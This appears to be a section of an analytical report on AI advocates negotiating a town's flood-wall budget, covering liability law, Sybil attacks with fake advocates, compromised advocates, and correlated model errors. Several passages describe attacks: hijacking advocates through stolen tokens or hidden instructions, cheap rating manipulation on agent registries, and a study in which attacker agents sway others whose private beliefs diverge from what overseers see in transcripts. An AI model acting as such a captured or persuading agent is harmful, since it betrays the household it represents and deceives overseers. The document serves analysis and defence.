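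Such a gap would exist if the household that wants $4 million had told its advocate to protect every street, and the advocate had dropped this condition during the talks for reasons nobody could have foreseen. But Matthias's argument seems too strong for this case. The advocate's provider may know that its advocates sometimes drop conditions, even if it can't predict a particular mistake. It chose to sell them anyway, and it could have made them ask before giving up a condition.

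Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how human operators can get too much of the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system's reputation and its makers. Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In one of her cases, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, much of the blame fell on the operators, although a light in the control room had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

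In the town, this could happen to a clerk who has ten minutes to approve the result of 36 conversations. A clerk without the power to overrule that result is there mainly to take the blame. The households could be blamed too. If an advocate's provider sends its customers a weekly summary, it can say after the flood that they had every chance to object, though few Habermolt users ever revised what their agents wrote. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule it.

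### Who could have known, and who could have changed it?

Thompson's conditions suggest asking what each party could have known and controlled before the flood.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have controlled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Household (the principal) | Its own wishes; the engineers' warning, if its advocate passed it on | Its instructions; whether to approve the report or replace the advocate |
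| Advocate's provider | How its advocates conduct interviews and negotiate; complaints from other customers | The advocate's instructions and limits; which warnings it must pass on |
| Model developer | The model's general tendencies, but probably nothing about this town | Training and safeguards; whether to withdraw the model |
| Platform operator | The messages, the reports and the engineers' warning | Who may take part; what advocates see; whether to pause the vote |
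| Author of the aggregation rule | That a median can leave a minority badly off | The rule itself, including any minimum protection for each street |

In this case, whoever wrote the rule is most accountable. Anyone who chose the median could have foreseen that five households might leave a street unprotected, and could have excluded any budget that did so. The rule would probably have been written by the town council, perhaps advised by the company that runs the platform.

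The rule is also the easiest part of the process to examine afterward. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how well different kinds of automated system can supply six types of evidence about a decision. It finds that fixed-rule systems supply five of the six by design, while systems of AI agents fully supply none. This is one researcher's analysis using his own framework, not a test of real systems, but it fits the town, where the median is far easier to check than an advocate's reasons.

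Solozobov also gives an example in which no single part is clearly at fault. A bank's model assigns a payment a fraud score of 0.72, just below the 0.75 that would trigger a review, and the payment turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it badly, the threshold may have been wrong for that type of payment, or the two may have been a poor match. Similarly, each advocate's report could be reasonable, and taking the median could be a sensible way to set most budgets but not a budget that determines whether a street floods.

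### What agency law asks of agents and principals

US agency law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others, as Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. A principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent must then be loyal, putting the principal's interests ahead of its own. It must also take reasonable care, stay within its authority and pass on relevant information. In return, the principal must cover the costs and legal risks of the agent's authorized acts.

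An agent's authority can be broader than the principal's exact words. In one of Desai and Riedl's examples, a boss tells an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by 9 a.m. and doesn't say how. The assistant picks a $150 courier over a $75 one. This is probably within the assistant's authority, because a reasonable person could understand the instruction that way. By the same logic, an advocate told only to "get the wall built this year" might have authority to accept $5 million for a household that wants $4 million.

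Agency law also protects the people an agent deals with. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent without actual authority can still bind a principal if the principal's words or conduct led someone else to reasonably believe the agent had it, which is called ostensible authority. If advocates counted as agents, a household that registered its advocate with the town might have to honor a promise the advocate made to a neighbor about construction traffic, even if the household had privately forbidden such promises. Principals trying to escape such a deal usually argue that they never had an agent or that the agent exceeded its authority.

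Desai and Riedl think treating software as a legal agent would be a mistake. Software can't consent to the relationship, and the threat of a penalty doesn't deter it. A disloyal human agent can lose their pay, owe damages or face prosecution. An AI advocate has no money and no legal personality, so the Mill Street household couldn't sue it and would have to bring its claim against a person or a company.

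Companies may still try to blame the software. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could get a discount. When he took his claim to a tribunal, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Desai and Riedl worry that giving software legal personality would make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility this way.

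Agency law can give engineers a list of problems to solve. For example, software can limit what an agent can do, and developers can train agents to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) shows why this training matters. A developer's idea of what is harmless can override what the user wants, and a platform's hidden instructions can divert some of the benefit to the platform.

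This approach may prevent some harm, but it doesn't determine who pays for harm that still occurs. It also draws mainly on one legal tradition. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that work on AI and agency law relies heavily on common law, the judge-made law of countries such as England and the United States, and leaves out civil, religious and customary law.

### What do current laws settle?

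California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that they aren't liable because the AI caused the harm autonomously. In court, this rules out the excuse that Matthias's argument would give a developer or an advocate's provider.

Under AB 316, defendants can still dispute whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and whether someone else was at fault. With nine advocates, a provider can blame the other eight providers, the town and the rule, so it has little need to blame its own AI. AB 316 therefore settles much less about who is liable when many agents contribute than when only one does.

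The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) does more to help a victim with several possible defendants. EU countries must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers only products that go on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer whose defective product injures someone or damages their private property must compensate them, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or link that is likely.

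If two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from either. Suppose defects in two advocates together caused €90,000 of flood damage, and one provider is bankrupt. The other could have to pay all €90,000 and then try to recover a share from the bankrupt company. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. A provider might therefore be liable for an advocate that works well alone but predictably gives in to other advocates.

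The directive probably wouldn't help Mill Street, because every advocate in the example worked properly. An advocate isn't defective because it reports that a household wants a cheap wall. Using the median may have been a bad choice, but a council's voting rule isn't obviously a product, and the law in many places gives public bodies some protection from lawsuits over policy choices.

The EU AI Act (2024) assigns duties before any harm happens. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for purely personal purposes. The town would probably be a deployer, while a household using an advocate privately would not. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, providers must manage risks, keep technical documents, and design the systems to keep records and allow human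 oversight. Deployers of these systems must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs.

These duties may not apply to the flood wall, because a town budget isn't clearly on the Act's list of high-risk uses. They also aren't in force yet. Chaturvedi and colleagues give a start date of August 2, 2026, but a July 2026 amendment moved it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

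Even when the duties apply, they mostly concern individual systems. Nine providers could each comply while their advocates together leave Mill Street unprotected. Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules, but the Act doesn't give flooded residents a right to compensation. It might help them mainly through the logs, which could support a claim under another law.

### Who can act when the agents belong to different organizations?

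Because the law leaves so much unsettled, it matters who can set rules for the agents in advance. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, examined this in its August 2026 report for the Australian government, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The report sorts systems into three tiers by the minimum set of rules all the agents share.

| Tier | What it would mean in the town | Who can act |
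| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular governance | The town runs all nine advocates | The town, over the whole system |
| Federated governance | Several companies run advocates under a shared agreement | Each company, over its own advocates; the parties to the agreement or the platform, over what passes between them |
| Open environment | Advocates meet online with no common rules | Each operator, over its own advocate; anything wider needs voluntary cooperation |

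Under singular governance, the town can record every step and stop any advocate, but it still might not be able to identify a culprit, because harm can result from many actions that are each reasonable. The Gradient Institute calls this *diffuse causation* and attributes such harm only to the participating agents as a group. It therefore recommends deciding in advance which people or roles will be accountable. The town could name an official who must answer for the wall, whichever advocate had the most influence.

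The town may also be able to identify a bad message but not the person responsible for it if several advocates use the same account, or if one agent serves several households without recording which one it is acting for. Existing identity systems can prevent this if the town sets them up before the talks.

Under federated governance, no company can inspect or correct the whole system, so the agreement between the companies matters more. It can allocate liability, define terms and set out how to resolve disputes. Each company can also sign its part of a shared log, as agents do in Audita.

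The Gradient Institute gives the example of a company that lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. Partway through several days of negotiation, the company realizes it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The seller is another organization, so the company can't cancel the deal by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A final confirmation or a cooling-off period would have given the company time to step in. The town could likewise wait a week between the vote and the building contract, so that any household could challenge what its advocate had reported.

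In an open environment, nobody has the authority to issue identities to every agent, require shared records or shut an agent down. An advocate could break a promise and come back under another name. The town could refuse to deal with unidentified advocates, but it couldn't make every provider on the internet follow its rules.

The Gradient Institute wrote mainly for organizations. It doesn't directly analyze agents that consumers use to deal with one another, and it doesn't cover cases where a person breaks the agreed rules. It makes no policy recommendations. The tiers show who could prevent or correct a problem, not who has a legal duty to do so.

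### A provider that is easy to name, or an advocate that owes loyalty

If one model had set the budget, the Mill Street household would know which company made it and which council used it, an advantage over having nine providers who can blame one another. But knowing this wouldn't by itself give the household a claim against either. The company's contract would be with the town, and the company might have no duty to give any particular household's wishes a certain weight.

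Mutual funds are an older example of one party acting for many people who want different things. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* describes how a few asset managers vote the shares of huge numbers of investors while knowing little about what each investor wants. The managers are easy to identify, but they don't necessarily represent an individual investor's views.

A personal advocate could do better than a single model because it has only one principal. A single model serving nine households can't put each of them first when they want different budgets. A human agent in that position would have a conflict of interest and would generally need the informed consent of everyone involved.

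In practice, though, this loyalty is often missing. Li and Shi note that developers mostly build and test agents to help the person they are talking to. In a negotiation, that person may be on the other side. If loyalty exists only in an advocate's instructions, its household has no one to sue. The provider itself has to accept the duty, but Desai and Riedl expect companies' terms of service to disclaim perfect performance, as ordinary software terms do.

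Households would also have to use their rights, because a duty of loyalty does little to protect people who never check whether their advocate has kept it. Asset managers have started to let investors choose a voting policy, but in a Vanguard pilot, only 2% of eligible investors did so.

Loyalty wouldn't have saved Mill Street either. The household's advocate was fully loyal when it reported $8 million. The other eight were loyal too, but they had no duty to Mill Street.

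Suppose instead that Mill Street's advocate had wrongly reported $3 million. The median would have fallen to $3 million, and the recorded interview would show that the advocate had misrepresented its household. But even an honest report would have produced a median of $4 million, too little to protect the street, so the provider could argue that its mistake didn't cause the flood. A human agent might lose their fee for disloyalty even if it didn't cause the harm. The town could likewise require providers to refund their customers in such cases, but a refund wouldn't cover the flood damage.

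Mill Street's residents therefore need both a loyal advocate and someone with a duty to everyone the decision affects. The town could accept that duty under either design by explaining the result to each household, refusing any budget that leaves a street unprotected without its residents' consent, and setting aside money for compensation. If it uses advocates, the town could also admit only providers that accept a written duty of loyalty to the households they represent. Mill Street's residents could then hold their provider accountable for how well they were represented, and the town for the missing part of the wall.

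## How can fake or compromised advocates change the outcome?

The town can enforce a provider's duty of loyalty only if it knows which household each advocate represents. But one household could register several advocates under invented names, and an outsider could take over a real household's advocate.

### Extra votes in the flood-wall town

Suppose the household that wants $5 million registers two fake advocates, and both report $10 million. The reports, in millions of dollars, are now 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 and 10, and the median rises from $4 million to $5 million. With four fake advocates, it rises to $6 million. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one party enters a process under many false identities to gain influence.

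The median is still strategy-proof, meaning a household can't gain by misreporting, but it can gain by sending extra reports. The fake advocates don't have to exaggerate. If both reported $5 million, the median would still be $5 million, and anyone looking for inflated figures would find none.

The table compares the median with the mean when every fake reports $10 million, the highest amount the town allows.

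| Fake advocates | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $4 million | $4.44 million |
| 2 | $5 million | $5.45 million |
| 4 | $6 million | $6.15 million |
| 6 | $8 million | $6.67 million |
| 10 | $10 million | $7.37 million |

A few fake advocates shift the results of the two rules about equally far. With more fakes, the median does worse than the other rule, and ten fakes control it completely because they outnumber the nine real advocates.

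### Why strangers can't prove they are different people

The name "Sybil attack" comes from research on computer networks that keep copies of a file on several machines in case one is hostile. The copies give no protection if the same attacker owns all the machines. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that such attacks are practically always possible unless a central authority vouches that each identity belongs to a different party.

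Without that authority, two strangers can show they are separate only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard computing puzzles at the same time. But an attacker with 100 times the computing power of the weakest legitimate participant can pose as 100 participants. If the tests happen at different times, one computer can pass any number of them.

Having members vouch for newcomers doesn't solve this. If the town accepts anyone three members vouch for, an attacker who gets three fakes in can add as many more as they like. Douceur also showed that members have to test newcomers at the same time. If nine honest members test at different times, and a newcomer needs only three of them to vouch for it, even an attacker with the weakest computer can get in under three names by presenting a different one to each group of three.

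Douceur's paper opens with a remark by Judith Donath that people can supposedly have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy used to limit the number of fake personas in an online discussion, because somebody had to write each one's messages. A language model can now give hundreds of invented households their own interviews, opinions and writing styles, so a newcomer's ability to explain their views is now only weak evidence that they are real.

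The flood-wall town is better protected than Douceur's networks because it is itself a central authority and can check nine households against its property records. An online consultation that anyone can join is more exposed. Douceur also warned against relying on an outside authority without recognizing it. One storage network identified machines partly by their internet addresses, which helped only because a central body controlled address assignment. A proposed change to the addressing system would have removed much of that control. A town that allowed one advocate per phone number would depend on the phone companies in the same way.

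### Moltbook and the ERC-8004 registries

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote on one another's posts. In early 2026, it claimed 1.5 million registered agents. The security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access the site's database, which listed only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program because the site didn't limit how fast agents could be registered. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person running a script.

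This shows that the number of agents in an open system is a poor measure of the number of people behind them. It doesn't show that Moltbook's users were cheating, since the site was an experiment and Wiz doesn't report whether owners used their agents to vote together.

Stronger evidence of manipulation comes from ERC-8004, a standard for public registries of AI agents. The registries give each agent an identity and let others rate it, so that strangers can decide whether to trust it. They are stored on blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined all registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. More than 170,000 agents had registered, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service.

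The registries stop an agent's owner or operator from rating it, but an owner can get around this by opening a new account. Xiong and colleagues looked for such accounts by tracing each reviewer's first funds and flagging reviewers whose funds came from the same source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | Median cost of a rating |
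| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds is indirect evidence of fake reviewers, since a platform that sets up accounts for many unrelated customers could leave the same trace. The true share of fake reviewers may therefore be lower. But accounts in the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, leaving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent customers. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings to compare, the flagged ratings had raised the typical affected agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

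Manipulating a score was also cheap. The registries' built-in summary is a mean, and the typical agent needed one more top rating to reach 90 out of 100. On Base, that rating cost about 1/259 of the median amount an agent had received in payments. At that price, ten false reports in the households' multimillion-dollar dispute would cost less than three cents.

Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with a median or a trimmed mean, which ignores the most extreme ratings. This is good advice for the registries, which put almost no limit on the size of a rating. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. The change would do much less for the town, which already caps reports at $10 million. The researchers also recommend limiting influence per principal instead of per account. The town needs that limit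 but can't apply it without knowing which accounts belong to the same principal.

### A tenth of a vote for newcomers

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) suggests a partial solution for systems that can't identify principals. In its protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, new agents start with the minimum voting weight and gain more as other agents accept their work. One party with *m* new identities can therefore add at most about *m* times the minimum weight to any vote.

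If the nine established advocates had one vote each and new ones had a tenth of a vote, two fakes would no longer move the median. It would take 11 fakes to raise the median to $5 million and 91 to set it at $10 million. Johnson concedes that this is weak protection when agents cost almost nothing to create, because someone who can make two fakes can probably make 91. Johnson also recommends limits on how quickly identities can be created, registration costs for the companies or people who operate agents, and monitoring for suspicious patterns.

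Johnson tested parts of the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents, some of them malicious, but none had several identities, so the limit on Sybil attacks is untested. The limit would also reduce the voting power of honest newcomers. A family that had just moved to Mill Street would get a tenth of a vote on the wall meant to protect it.

### Nine reports from one source

Advocates also make factual claims, such as that a $4 million wall will fail. The town may believe a claim more readily if many advocates make it, even if they all got it from the same source.

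Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a report an epistemic Sybil if it adds no information to the reports the town already has:

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Θ is the fact in question, R is the set of existing reports, Z is the new report, and I is how much Z reveals about Θ to someone who already knows R. Even an honest advocate can be an epistemic Sybil if it repeats what another one said.

Suppose the town thinks the wall is as likely to fail as to hold. Two advocates, each right 70% of the time, say it will fail. If they judged independently, the probability of failure is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. If one copied the other, it is 70%. The messages are the same in both cases, so no method can always give the right probability from the messages alone.

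Bara tested this with a small language model that read memos about invented companies and estimated their revenue. A program then combined the estimates into a range that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. With one estimate, the range contained it 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, that rate fell to 26.3%, because the program treated them as 32 independent pieces of evidence and made the range far too narrow. With 16 estimates from 16 separate memos, the same program's range contained the true revenue 92.7% of the time.

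Repeated readings can still add something, because one reader may catch what another missed. In Bara's mathematical model, *m* reports are worth

m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)]

independent ones, where ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated. Bara's measurements imply a ρ of about 0.81, so nine reports from one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports. The correlation was high partly because the same model made similar mistakes each time it read a memo. A different model or a less artificial task could give a very different number.

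Checking whether reports sound alike didn't help count their sources. Bara had a program estimate the number of separate sources behind each group of four reports, based on how similar the wording was. Rewording the explanations raised the estimate by about 1.4, while using four real sources instead of one raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. An attacker could therefore get past such a check by wording the fake reports differently, and honest advocates with similar wording could look like copies.

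Households that agree should still have separate votes. Two households that each want to spend $2 million have separate claims on the budget, even if they formed their opinions from the same newspaper. But nine advocates who cite the same engineers' report give the town only one report's worth of evidence. The town could require advocates to name their sources, although Bara points out that participants gain by hiding a shared source, and that some, such as journalists, have good reasons to keep theirs confidential.

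### When an attacker captures a real advocate

A *compromised advocate* belongs to a real household, but an outsider has manipulated it so that it no longer serves that household. For example, the outsider might steal the advocate's login details or hide instructions in something it reads.

Moltbook's database exposed the access token of every registered agent, and anyone with a token could post and send messages as that agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes how such weaknesses make identities ambiguous. After a token is stolen, the record may show what an account did but not who was using it. Moltbook's team fixed the vulnerabilities within about three hours of Wiz's first message.

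If an attacker has an independent 2% chance of capturing each of the nine advocates, the chance of capturing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁹, or 16.6%. The chance of capturing a majority is about 4 in 10 million. With a single central model that is equally hard to capture, the attacker has a 2% chance of being able to choose any budget.

The last column of this table shows the worst case, in which the attacker captures the advocates whose reports matter most and has them all report $10 million.

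| Advocates captured | Probability | Highest possible median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 83.4% | $4 million |
| 1 | 15.3% | $5 million |
| 2 | 1.25% | $6 million |
| 3 | 0.06% | $8 million |
| 4 | About 1 in 55,000 | $9 million |
| 5 or more | About 4 in 10 million | $10 million |

An attacker is much more likely to compromise at least one of nine advocates than to compromise a single central model, but much less likely to do serious damage. Both designs leave an average of 0.18 households per decision without a faithful representative. With advocates, households usually lose their representatives one at a time, whereas a compromised central model leaves all nine without one at once.

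The advantage remains even if the advocates are considerably easier to capture than the central model, as is likely if households buy cheap ones. The chance of capturing a majority reaches 2% only when the chance of capturing each advocate is about 20%. But at that point the attacker captures at least one advocate 87% of the time, so a $1 million distortion could be routine.

These calculations depend heavily on the advocates being independent, which they aren't if they share a weakness, as Moltbook's agents did. The calculations also assume that a captured advocate changes only its own report. If the advocates talk before reporting, the captured one may influence the others' reports.

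Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had groups of ten agents discuss a factual question, such as where a painter was born, for 16 rounds. In some groups, one or three of the agents were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers also asked the other agents privately for their answers. The share of ordinary agents that ended with the false answer was 0.6% with no attacker, 44.8% with one, and 60.5% with three.

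An overseer reading the transcript would have underestimated how many agents had changed their answers under the attackers' influence. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. Agents that still gave the right answer in private publicly rejected the false one only 61.9% of the time.

The other agents in a group didn't help much either. An ordinary agent paired with one attacker adopted the false answer 45.6% of the time. In groups of ten, the rate on the same questions was 39.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

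In the town, capturing the advocate for the household that wants $4 million has the same effect as bribing it. Its report of $10 million raises the median to $5 million. The captured advocate might also persuade two others, one for the household that wants $3 million and one for a household that wants $2 million, that any wall under $8 million will fail. If both then report $8 million, the median becomes $8 million, and the attacker gets the result of capturing three advocates by capturing one.

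Real advocates might be harder to sway than Huang and colleagues' agents, which had no household's instructions to follow, had no warning about attackers, and ran on the same model as the rest of their group. An advocate with a recorded figure from its household could stick to that figure. But the figure often depends on facts about costs and risks, and an advocate that believes a false claim about them may honestly think its household would want to change the figure.

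### A rule that ignores numbers

Some aggregation rules can resist fake advocates without checking anyone's identity. A rule is *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by adding fake participants. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location on Discrete Structures* (2019) describes this property as a refinement of truthfulness for open, anonymous settings such as the internet. The research is about placing a facility on a line or network, but choosing a budget between zero and $10 million is mathematically the same as choosing a point on a line.

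*Manipulation-resistant facility location mechanisms for ZV-line graphs* (2018) mentions two trivial examples of manipulation-resistant rules. One always picks the same outcome, whatever people report, and the other always follows one particular person.

A slightly more useful rule comes from a result by Moulin that *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations* (2020) describes. For *n* advocates, the town sets *n* − 1 "phantom" reports in advance and takes the median of the advocates' reports and the phantoms together. If every phantom is $5 million, the result is $5 million unless every advocate reports less or every advocate reports more. Fake advocates can't move the result, because real households want amounts on both sides of $5 million.

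But the real households can't change it either, so whoever chose $5 million has in effect set the budget. Any false-name-proof rule that treats participants alike can protect a default, but it can't give a majority more weight than a minority. Suppose one household wants $1 million and another wants $8 million, and then seven more join that also want $8 million. The rule can't move the budget closer to $8 million, because the household that already wanted that amount could have invented the other seven.

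### Checking who is behind an advocate

If the town wants the number of advocates on each side to matter, it has to make sure that each household gets only one. *Proof of personhood* refers to checks that each account belongs to a different human being. These checks may use identity documents, face or eye scans, or in-person meetings. Douceur noted that methods for establishing identities online generally depended on some direct interaction in the physical world. The town could ask one member of each household to come to the town hall.

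Every such check keeps out some real people, such as those who are housebound, have no documents or don't trust the office that keeps the records. Excluding them can distort the vote as much as fake advocates do. If the households that want $8 million and $9 million fail the check, the median of the remaining seven reports falls to $3 million. Two fake advocates reporting zero would have lowered it by the same amount. A town that cares only about keeping fakes out could make its result less accurate, especially if the people who fail the check tend to want the same thing.

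Identity checks also reduce privacy, because the interviews may reveal a household's finances and fears along with its name. One office could check identities and issue anonymous voting tokens, and another could count the reports without learning whose they were. But this would make it harder for an auditor to compare a suspicious report with the household's interview. A household could also sell its token, and the check would still show a real person behind the account.

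*Signed delegation* links each advocate to its household. The household uses a private digital key to sign a statement that names its advocate, limits what it may do and sets an expiry date. The town accepts reports only from advocates with a valid statement. If households hold their own keys, an attacker who breaks into the town's database can't sign new statements for them. Moltbook, by contrast, kept the tokens for all its agents in one place.

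This still requires an identity check, because the town must know which keys belong to real households. People also lose keys, and an impostor may be able to abuse the process for replacing them. If the advocates come from different companies, the companies need a common way to identify them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing.

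A signature doesn't show that an advocate is still faithful. If an attacker manipulates the advocate after the household has signed, the advocate's report will still carry a valid statement. Limits on what an advocate can report can reduce the damage. If the household that wants $4 million signs a maximum of $4.5 million, the town's software can reject a report of $10 million, and capturing that advocate can raise the median to $4.5 million at most. The software would have to keep the maximum secret from the other advocates, which could otherwise use it in bargaining.

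The town could also mail or phone each household with its advocate's final figure and ask the household to confirm it before the count. A captured advocate couldn't easily alter a message that doesn't pass through it. Nine households would need only nine phone calls, but in a consultation with 10,000 participants, many people probably wouldn't reply, and the organizers would have to decide whether to count their advocates' reports anyway.

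## Do many agents remove the single point of failure?

Nine advocates look safer than one central model because a fault in one leaves eight that still work. This protection depends on the advocates failing independently.

Suppose each of a town's nine AI advocates has a 30% chance of wrongly concluding that a $4 million flood wall would protect every street. If their errors are independent, the chance that a majority are wrong is 9.9%. If they all make the same errors, the chance is still 30%. The town might then be worse off than with one model, because nine matching opinions look like strong evidence.

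### How many independent agents are there?

Suppose every advocate estimates a cost, and the town averages the estimates. If each estimate has an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), the average of N independent estimates has a variance of σ²/N. Now let ρ be the correlation between any two advocates' errors, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always match. The variance of the average becomes (σ²/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ], which is what the town would get from this many independent advocates:

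effective number = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Bara used this formula for repeated readings of one memo. As N grows, the effective number of advocates approaches 1/ρ, so adding more soon stops helping.

| Correlation of errors | 9 agents count as | 100 agents count as | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.396 (different models) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.679 (copies of one model) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

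If each advocate's estimate is typically off by $1 million, the average of nine independent estimates is typically off by about $330,000. The average is typically off by about $680,000 if the estimates come from nine different models, and by about $850,000 if they come from nine copies of one model.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) report the two positive correlations in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They gave four small open models pairs of answers from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and asked which answer was correct. Each agent worked alone, so the correlation didn't come from agents imitating one another. The correlation ranged from 0.588 between copies of Llama to 0.833 between copies of Mistral.

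The researchers also had copies of Llama bet on the answers in a simulated prediction market. An agent could see the current price and bet if it was more confident than the price implied. Winners kept their money for later questions, which should have given accurate agents more influence. But markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one agent alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

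Training a model to give the answers people prefer seems to make this worse. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger version's accuracy also rose, from 67.9% to 78.1%. The same training can make a model more accurate on its own but less useful as a backup for its copies.

Giving ten copies different roles, such as skeptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy. Advocates for opposed households also have different roles, so their errors might be less correlated than those of plain copies. But TruthfulQA may exaggerate the problem, because models that learn from human writing tend to pick up the same misconceptions.

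### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) made a much larger comparison, using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models both got a question wrong on the HELM leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

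Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. So a town that buys the best model from each of several companies may get less variety than the number of companies suggests.

Shared errors also weaken the checks on advocates. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was particularly strong for models from the same company.

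They then simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so the 20% isn't a measure of error. But if one model ranks an applicant too low, the applicant can't count on the next firm's model to rank them higher.

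### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Agents can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of error on the easy half of the questions and a 55% chance on the hard half. The errors of two agents with nothing in common would still have a correlation of about 0.30, because both do badly on the hard half.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model that allows for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it turned slightly negative. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation, so an estimate of shared failure means little unless the researcher can justify the baseline.

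But adjusting for question difficulty can also hide real correlation between models. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost independent. The only evidence of a question's difficulty was how those models did on it, so mistakes they shared were attributed to hard questions. As the researchers added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's reappeared. They conclude that the HELM data can't settle the matter. In the Hugging Face data, they still found groups of models that behaved alike, and these groups corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to any subject the models were good at.

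The dispute is about why models fail together, but the town would suffer whatever the cause. In the example with easy and hard questions, a majority of nine agents would be wrong 31% of the time, slightly more often than one agent alone. The cause does affect which remedy would work. Buying a different model helps if the first one has a weakness that others don't share. If every model finds the question hard, the town instead needs better evidence from its engineers.

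*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) offers a way to choose models that are less likely to fail together. Tieman and Markou collected 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much two models' texts had in common by compressing them together, since texts with shared patterns take up less space. They adjusted for character frequency, then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks.

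Pairs of models whose texts had less in common also shared fewer wrong answers. Excess agreement fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, which is still above the 0 expected by chance. Similarity in meaning alone made almost no difference (0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different). The link is weak (a rank correlation of −0.216 after allowing for meaning and ability) and was clearly different from zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. Tieman and Markou allowed for wrong answers that many models tend to choose, but their baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so it may not fully answer the objection about hard questions.

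### Can competition make up for biased models?

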